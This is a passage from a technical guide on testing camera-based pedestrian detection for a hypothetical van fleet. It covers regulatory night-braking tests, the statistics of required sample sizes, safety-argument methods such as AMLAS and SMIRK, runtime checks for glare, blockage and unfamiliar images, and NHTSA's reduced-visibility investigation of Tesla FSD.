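The most prominent night tests of complete vehicles concern automatic braking for pedestrians. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which covers new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, these vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

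The rule's tests define daylight as 2,000 lux or more and darkness as 0.2 lux or less, not counting the vehicle's own headlamps. The van company's night condition, lit streets at 1 to 50 lux, falls between the two. Passing the dark test would be good evidence about performance under the van's headlamps, but it would not cover street lamps, which cast coloured light and leave dark stretches between them. Europe's rating programme, Euro NCAP, runs some of its night pedestrian tests under street lamps, which is closer to the van company's claim.

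The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, tests cars at night on an unlit track. The car drives at 12 to 37 mph (about 20 to 60 km/h) towards an adult dummy that either crosses the road or represents someone walking along it. In the first round, in 2022, four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating. Carrier Management (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that existing pedestrian systems "weren't performing well in the dark".

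IIHS also reported in January 2025 that two of the three car models it tested usually hit a dummy wearing reflective strips like a road worker's, a failure few developers would have anticipated. Under headlamps, the strips appear as bright, separate bars on a dark figure. Darkening a daytime photograph of a road worker does not produce that pattern, because by day the strips are about as bright as the rest of the jacket.

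Results for newer cars remain mixed. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) describes preliminary NHTSA tests on model year 2025 cars in which braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The agency ran the tests for its New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers. It had decided to add pedestrian braking to the program from model year 2026 but postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

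On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the rule's main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although the headline of FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reads as if the extension were final. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' group, is also challenging the rule in court. The court put that case on hold in February 2025, and it was still on hold in spring 2026, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

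Track tests give strong evidence about whether a vehicle can stop in a given set-up, but weak evidence about how often it will. If a vehicle passes five runs in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The runs also use the same dummy on the same stretch of asphalt, in the same evening's weather.

### How many encounters a claim needs

An encounter here means one van approaching one pedestrian once. If the detector misses a share $q$ of pedestrians and the encounters are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a miss with probability $(1-q)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $q$ is below 1 per cent, the company needs

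$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge 299 .$$

Each combination of light and angle that the company claims separately needs another 299 encounters. The van claim covers 27 combinations, so it needs 8,073 encounters, about five times the minimum for the 95 per cent detection rate that the company actually claims.

The smallest possible test is also a bad one, because it fails good detectors. A detector that misses only one pedestrian in 1,000 is ten times better than it has to be, but over 8,073 encounters it will probably miss about eight, and a single miss fails the test. The company can allow some misses if it decides how many beforehand and enlarges the test to keep the same confidence:

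| Misses allowed per combination | Encounters per combination | Encounters for all 27 | Chance that the good detector passes one | Chance that it passes all 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 8,073 | 74% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 473 | 12,771 | 92% | 10% |
| 2 | 628 | 16,956 | 97% | 49% |

The last column assumes different pedestrians in every combination. A company that cannot record that many should decide before it starts recording to claim fewer combinations or a higher miss rate.

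Video makes the numbers look easier to reach than they are. A camera at 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames from 100 one-second clips, but a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one frame is usually still missed in the next. For $N$ frames in clips of $m$ frames each, with a correlation $\rho$ between the results for two frames of the same clip, the equivalent number of independent frames is

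$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to $3{,}000/27.1$, or about 111, independent frames. One frame from each clip would have given 100. Longer clips would add almost nothing, because at any clip length the total cannot exceed $100/0.9$, also about 111. A much larger total requires more clips, with more people in more places.

Ignoring the correlation produces a very misleading claim. If the detector misses nobody in 3,000 independent frames, its miss rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For 111 frames, the limit is 2.7 per cent. The second figure is approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the probability of no misses. The company also cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test without misses, so it has to take the value from an earlier test or count each clip as one encounter.

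### From detector scores to the moving vehicle

Two detectors with the same score can lead to very different numbers of collisions. If both find pedestrians in 95 per cent of frames, one might miss a random frame in every twenty, which a van's software can bridge by remembering where the person was. The other might miss one person in twenty for the whole approach, so the van doesn't brake for that person. A detector can also find someone too late. The van needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a first detection at 20 metres won't prevent the collision, even though most of the frames that follow count as successes.

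False alarms also lengthen the stopping distance. The van claim allows one false box per 100 images, or 1,080 an hour at 30 frames per second. The van must not brake for them, so the software has to wait until a box persists for several frames before braking. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a news report on the proposed delay, mentions truck drivers whose emergency brakes responded to the shadow of an overpass. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane.

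Lambertenghi and colleagues set component scores beside driving results. For the component test they altered rendered street images and measured the overlap score of SegFormer, a segmentation network. For the system test they let steering networks drive ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, while a program altered every camera frame. These are averages over five strengths of each alteration:

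| Alteration | Segmentation overlap | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |

Impulse noise harmed segmentation more than almost anything else but hardly affected driving. Contrast and snow barely changed the segmentation score, but each caused many failures in one simulator and few in the other. The simulators model the car's movement differently, and each used a separately trained network.

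This comparison is indirect because the component and system tests used different networks with different tasks. It does show that a list of harmful alterations made for one network may be wrong for another. To show that a network's component score is misleading about the system it belongs to, researchers would have to measure the network's steering errors on recorded images and then let the same network drive. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that tests on recorded images do not adequately reveal failures of the whole system.

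A car can also complete the drive while steering poorly. With Gaussian noise in Udacity, the cars that reached the end swayed in their lane far more than usual, and jitter rose from 2.8 to 44.8 per cent on the study's scale.

Full vehicle tests cost too much to repeat for all 27 combinations at every distance. The van company can use the detector tests to find the few combinations with the worst results, then drive the complete van at dummies under those conditions and record whether it stops, how far from the dummy it stops, and how often it brakes unnecessarily.

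### Ways in which a real test can mislead

Real images lose their value as a test once a developer uses them to choose between networks. Suppose ten versions of a detector each have a true detection rate of 95 per cent for pedestrians. If the company tests them all on the same 300 pedestrians and their errors are independent, the best will score about 97 per cent by luck. Reporting that figure for the chosen version repeats the mistake neurocat made with its rainy scenes. The remedy is to have someone outside the development team keep the final test images, and to collect new ones after a failed attempt, because fixing the failures and retesting on the same pedestrians also tunes the network to the test.

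Recording more nights in one city does not show how a detector's performance varies between cities. One city may have white LED lamps and another orange sodium ones, and cities also differ in lamp spacing, parked cars and winter clothing. Suppose the detection rate averages 97 per cent across cities, with a standard deviation of 3 points. It would then fall below 95 per cent in roughly a quarter of them. A company that tests in only one city has the equivalent of a single clip in the clustering formula, so it could measure that city's rate to a tenth of a point and still not know whether the next city belongs to that quarter.

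Tests that change the pose only in software are the easiest to mistake for tests with a physically moved sensor. In the simulator study, an alteration called "translate" was among the most harmful, cutting completed drives to 20 per cent in Udacity. But it only shifts the image, which roughly imitates a small turn of the camera. Even an exact warp leaves out everything that moves with the camera or the vehicle. For example, a remounted camera looks through a different part of the windscreen, with different reflections from the dashboard and perhaps a strip that the wipers do not reach.

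Cargo is the clearest case because it changes the camera's pose and the light together. When a load pushes down the rear of the van and tips the camera up by one degree, the headlamps tip up too, unless the van levels them automatically. The top edge of the low beam then rises by 70 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres, so it lights more of a pedestrian there and dazzles oncoming drivers. A program that tilts the recorded picture does not change which parts of the scene the beam lit. The company can test both changes together by loading the van with sandbags and driving the same street again after dark.

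## Deciding whether to trust the system and detecting untested conditions in use

Once the van company has training records, sweeps and street tests, someone has to decide whether the vans may rely on the detector. A safety argument sets out the grounds for that decision by stating a claim, the evidence for it, and why the evidence supports it. For example, the company might claim that the detector finds 95 per cent of pedestrians by day and offer a street test as evidence. The reasons would be that the test streets resemble the delivery routes, the developers never used the test images, and the labellers marked every pedestrian. Any of these reasons can be false even if the company calculated the detection rate correctly, so a reviewer needs to see them written down.

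### How AMLAS and SMIRK build the argument

In 2021, the University of York published a widely used method for writing such arguments, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages. In the first, the developer describes what the machine-learning component does in the vehicle and which safety requirements it has to meet. The second turns these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. The third justifies the data, the fourth covers training, and the fifth tests the trained network on data the development team has not used. The sixth covers how the network behaves once it is part of the vehicle, including how the system monitors the network's inputs and outputs.

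Augmentation belongs to the third and fourth stages, and the evidence that the network meets its robustness requirements comes from the fifth, so a developer who cites augmentation as proof of robustness has skipped that stage.

*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete worked example using SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar reports an object on a collision course, a detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the image and then reconstructs it, more accurately if the image resembles its training data. SMIRK brakes only if the detector finds a pedestrian and the autoencoder does not reject the image as unfamiliar. This reduces false braking, but SMIRK will not brake for a real pedestrian in an image that the autoencoder rejects.

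The performance requirements include finding 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. Another requirement applies to runs of five consecutive frames: the detector may miss a pedestrian in two or more of the five frames in at most 1 per cent of runs. This second requirement is stricter, because a detector that misses 7 per cent of pedestrians would have two or more misses in about 4 per cent of runs, if its misses are independent. To meet the limit, a detector would need to find about 97 per cent of pedestrians, and more if misses tend to occur together. A developer who reported only the first figure could pass a detector that fails the second requirement.

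SMIRK's robustness requirements are that the detector must work throughout the operating domain, whatever the pedestrian's pose, size or appearance. The domain, which Borg and colleagues describe as minimalistic, is a rural road in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. It excludes night, low sun, rain and dirt on the lens, and no requirement covers a camera that has moved. Borg and colleagues argue only for safety in the simulator, and leaving these conditions out is legitimate because they do so openly. The van company can copy the structure of the argument, but it can't learn anything from SMIRK's results about lighting or camera pose on real streets.

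### The decision for the vans

Suppose the company has tested its detector with nine cameras on one van, in one city. It planned to record 300 pedestrians in each light condition, so that the detector could miss up to eight at each angle and still show a detection rate of 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Few people were out at night, so the company recorded only 120 then. The whole example is invented, including the results in the table, and the grades are those defined earlier for robustness claims.

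| Part of the claim | Evidence held | Grade supported | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% found by day, at nine angles | 5 of 300 missed at the worst angle | 3 | Accept |
| 95% found in low sun and twilight, at nine angles | 21 of 300 missed at the worst angle, 17 of them within 25° of the sun | None, because the detector failed | Restrict to more than 25° from the sun, and retest before use |
| 95% found at night on lit streets, at nine angles | 4 of 120 missed at the worst angle | Not yet 3 | Test further |
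| At most one false box per 100 images | At the worst angle: 52 in 10,000 by day, 60 in 10,000 in low sun, 31 in 4,000 at night | 3 by day and in low sun | Accept for those two, test further at night |
| 5 to 40 m away, at least half visible, up to 50 km/h | Daytime test covers the full ranges | 3, as an average | Accept by day |
| Camera height 2.0 m ± 5 cm | Real images at 2.00 m, rendered images at both limits | 3 at 2.00 m, 1 elsewhere | Restrict to vans measured within 1 cm of 2.00 m, and test the limits |
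| Urban roads | One city | 3 for that city | Restrict to that city |
| Dry roads | No images in fog | None for fog | Restrict, by excluding fog |
| Angles between the nine (needed in use, though not in the claim) | Software sweep in half-degree steps by day, which agrees with the real results at the nine angles | 2, for simulated tilt | Accept by day |

The night result is weaker evidence than it looks. The detector found 96.7 per cent of pedestrians at the worst angle, but a detector with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent would do at least that well 28 per cent of the time. With four misses, the company would need a sample of 181 pedestrians to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 95 per cent. The night result for false boxes is also inconclusive. The detector produced 31 in 4,000 images, or 0.8 per 100, but even if the images are independent, the upper 95 per cent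 confidence limit is slightly above 1 per 100.

If the company raises the glare limit for low sun from 10 to 25 degrees after seeing where the detector missed pedestrians, it has to record new pedestrians to find out whether the new limit works. This would be true even if the existing recordings passed, for example with four misses among the 236 remaining pedestrians. The new limit also has to be one that a van can stay within, which is hard because a driver can't choose where pedestrians stand relative to the sun.

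For now, the vans can rely on the detector by day, without fog, in one city and with a measured camera height. This is much narrower than the original claim, but the company has evidence for all of it. The table covers only the detector, so the company needs the vehicle tests described earlier to show whether a van stops in time.

Now suppose the company had no test results, only the statement that it trained the detector with lighting and rotation augmentation. That statement would be true whether the detector missed five of the 300 pedestrians or fifty, so it meets no row of the table. A good average on altered, held-out car images would add grade 1 evidence but still meet no row, because most rows name real conditions and the last one requires every angle in the range.

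Reviewers can still use the training record to see which ranges the developers covered, and therefore where to look for failures. If tests under real street lamps went well, the record can also be a reason to expect similar results under a lamp slightly different from those tested.

### Checking exposure, blockage and the position of the sun

A restricted operating domain protects people only if the van or its driver notices when the van is outside it. The simplest checks use data the van already has. It can calculate where the sun is relative to the camera from the time, its satellite position and its heading. The company can then treat the system as outside its domain whenever a low sun is ahead, without analysing any image. This switches the system off more often than necessary, since a cloud or a building may hide the sun.

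The camera's exposure time and gain indicate how much light there is. Noon light is about 100,000 lux, so if exposure time multiplied by gain is more than 100,000 times its noon value, the road is receiving less than about 1 lux, the lowest light level the van claim covers. This estimate is rough because a dark road reflects a smaller share of the light than fresh snow does.

Glare and blockage usually affect only part of the image, so the program should divide the image into regions. Many clipped pixels in one region suggest glare, and a region that stays the same while the van moves suggests mud on the lens or a sticker on the windscreen. Thin, even dust is harder to detect because it lowers contrast without leaving a shape, and a clean image of a grey road under a grey sky also has little contrast.

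These checks measure the image, not the detector's performance, so the company still has to set their thresholds by recording the same pedestrians through clean and dirty glass and finding where the detection rate drops.

### Noticing that a camera has moved

Online camera calibration estimates the camera's pose while the vehicle is driving. When the vehicle drives straight ahead, stationary objects in the image appear to move outwards from a single point, which marks the direction of travel. If the camera turns or tips by one degree, this point shifts by about 17 pixels. The calibration program compares the point's position with the one measured when the camera was installed.

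Bumps and braking also tip the van. If they make individual pitch estimates vary by half a degree, the average of 100 independent estimates varies by only 0.05 degrees, so a lasting change of half a degree is clear after a short drive. Because averaging takes time, it reveals a bent bracket some minutes after the van hits the kerb. The average alone cannot show whether the bracket is bent or cargo has lowered the rear of the van, but the cause hardly matters for this detector because both count towards the same two-degree limit.

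A change in camera height is harder to measure. The road appears to move through the image more slowly from a higher camera, so the program can calculate the height from this motion and the van's speed. But a 5-centimetre change is only 2.5 per cent of a 2-metre height, and tyre wear can cause an error nearly as large. As the tread wears from 8 millimetres to 2, the tyre's radius shrinks by nearly 2 per cent, and a speed calculated from wheel rotation becomes wrong by the same amount. Measuring the height with a tape measure at each service would be more reliable.

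Unlike a bird's-eye-view network, the company's detector cannot use the corrected extrinsics. When the camera leaves the tested range, the van can therefore only issue a warning and stop relying on the detector.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Exposure and calibration checks test for particular faults. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch conditions that nobody listed. It scores each image or object by how much it differs from the training data, and can do this with an autoencoder, as in SMIRK, or with the perception network's own features. The developer uses ordinary images to set a threshold and accepts that some of them will cause false alarms.

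Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured this for object detectors in *VOS*. They trained a detector on the driving dataset BDD100K, then showed it photographs from two general collections, COCO and OpenImages, with object classes that it had not been trained on. They set each threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 5 per cent of familiar objects:

| Method | Unfamiliar COCO objects rejected | Unfamiliar OpenImages objects rejected | Familiar objects wrongly rejected |
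|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own class score | 19% | 21% | 5% |
| VOS, trained on artificial outliers | 56% | 64% | 5% |

VOS creates artificial outliers from the network's features. It fits a distribution to the features of each known class, samples unlikely points from it, and trains the network to separate them from ordinary objects. This training nearly tripled the share of unfamiliar objects the system rejected, but the system still accepted more than a third of them.

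False alarms matter as much as misses because unfamiliar conditions are rare. If they make up 1 per cent of what the van sees, a check that finds 56 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would raise 56 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 images. Only about one alarm in ten would be genuine, and a driver would soon ignore the alarms. Waiting for several alarms in a row before warning the driver removes those caused by random noise, but a harmless mural that stays in view for ten seconds would still trigger a warning.

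The VOS experiment tested new kinds of object, so its rates may not apply to glare or a tilted camera. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger, because the detector may handle an unusual bus shelter without difficulty but miss a person in a dark coat on an ordinary street. Lighting augmentation may weaken a check that uses the network's features, because it trains the network to give the same output for bright and dark images. The features may then change little as the light fades, even if the detection rate is falling. The company should therefore test the check on the same real images as the detector, and count how many of the missed pedestrians were in images where the check raised an alarm.

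### Comparing the camera with a second kind of sensor

Two cameras facing the same low sun can fail at the same time. Radar and lidar emit their own signals and do not depend on daylight, so disagreement between one of them and the camera can reveal a failure that the image alone does not.

Disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. Suppose a camera misses 5 per cent of pedestrians and a radar independently misses 20 per cent. The camera alone will detect 19 per cent of pedestrians and the radar alone 4 per cent, so they will disagree about 23 per cent, and the camera will usually be right. An alarm limited to cases where only the radar reports something would catch four-fifths of the camera's misses, but radar echoes from manhole covers and bridges would also trigger it.

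The two sensors' failures are often not independent, because heavy rain affects both and a child is harder for both to detect than an adult. The company therefore can't assume that both will miss the same pedestrian only 1 per cent of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. It would have to measure the joint failures, which takes a large test because they are rare.

### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

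An open US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns this kind of run-time check. FSD is a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. The road-safety agency NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, partly to assess how well FSD could detect and respond to such conditions.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the agency's investigation, describes the "degradation detection system" that Tesla developed when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The system was meant to recognise when visibility was too poor for the cameras. The agency is concerned that it fails to detect glare and airborne obscurants such as dust, or fails to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes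 the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and expanded it from about 2.4 million vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754. NHTSA lists nine incidents, in which one person died and one was injured, and is examining six more that may be related. The count may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for such crashes. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the nine incidents, because the public summaries do not include how often the system encountered glare or dust and warned in time.

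The timing of a warning can matter as much as whether it comes. If a driver at 50 km/h gets an alert two seconds before reaching a stopped car, takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the vehicle still hits the car at about 26 km/h. A test that counted this alert as a successful detection would miss that it came too late. The company should measure the time between the loss of visibility and the warning, and compare it with the time a driver needs.

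#### Tesla's position

Tesla generally maintains that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. Tesla has also changed the system with an update it began developing in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it.

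On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a new method called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The agency has asked for the tests behind that statement. No processing can restore pixels that the sensor itself has clipped, so whether the method works depends on how often glare clips them. The published documents contain no measurements of how often this happens.

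Much of Tesla's account is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response, so the agency released no version of it.

#### What the agency has asked for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, lists what anyone assessing a run-time check should want to know. For two versions of Tesla's visibility failsafe, NHTSA asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, cases where the failsafe correctly stayed silent, and missed conditions, along with the threshold and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust. It asks how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility, then to alert the driver, then to disengage. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct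 sunlight.

The agency also asks whether changes that reduced false braking caused the system to miss more real cases. An accurate check provides little protection if the driver overlooks the warning, and the agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and how this affected drivers.

In the letter, the agency also quotes a Tesla post advertising that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks for evidence of whether this matches the system's capabilities in testing or use. Tesla's statement is a grade 3 claim in the terms used for the vans.

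Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA describes as apparently relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, so its title should not count as evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

#### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the crashes. The answer on correct and false alarms was still due in August. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) includes a timeline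 that lists no step in this investigation after the March upgrade. The agency has therefore raised a concern but has not announced that it found the system defective.

The case concerns whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver. The agency's documents do not describe how Tesla augmented its training images, so they cannot show whether different augmentation would have prevented a crash.

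### Changes that should reopen the decision

The van company's decision applies to the system and conditions it tested. The company should write down in advance which changes would cancel the decision, because a manager with vans waiting for delivery is likely to see any one change as minor.

| Change | What may differ | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New camera model or lens | Noise, clipping, glare and focal length | All light conditions and angles |
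| New mounting, bracket or windscreen | Camera pose, reflections and obstructions | Camera survey, then the conditions where the detector did worst |
| New image processing or exposure control | Every pixel value that the network receives | All light conditions, starting with night |
| Retrained network | Any result, including those that were good before | The full test, on new pedestrians |
| New season | Sun height, clothing, leaves and snow | The affected light conditions |
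| New city or country | Street lamps, road layout, clothing and vehicles | A new street test in that region |

Season and region can together determine which lighting conditions the vans meet. In Trondheim, Norway, the noon sun on 21 December is only about 3 degrees above the horizon. The company defines day as a sun above 5 degrees, so its accepted daytime condition does not occur there on that date. The vans would spend the few hours of daylight in the low-sun condition, which the detector failed.

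A change in image processing is easy to overlook because it may arrive in a supplier's software update. If the company kept raw sensor data from its test, it can run the recordings through the new processing and compare the results with the old ones. This can quickly reveal a serious loss of performance, but it cannot test a new exposure setting, because the recordings already contain the old exposure's noise and motion blur.

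The company should also reopen the decision after repeated alarms or any confirmed miss that the run-time checks did not catch. To investigate, it has to know which network, camera software and mounting each van had at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed its visibility update or which vehicles had it.
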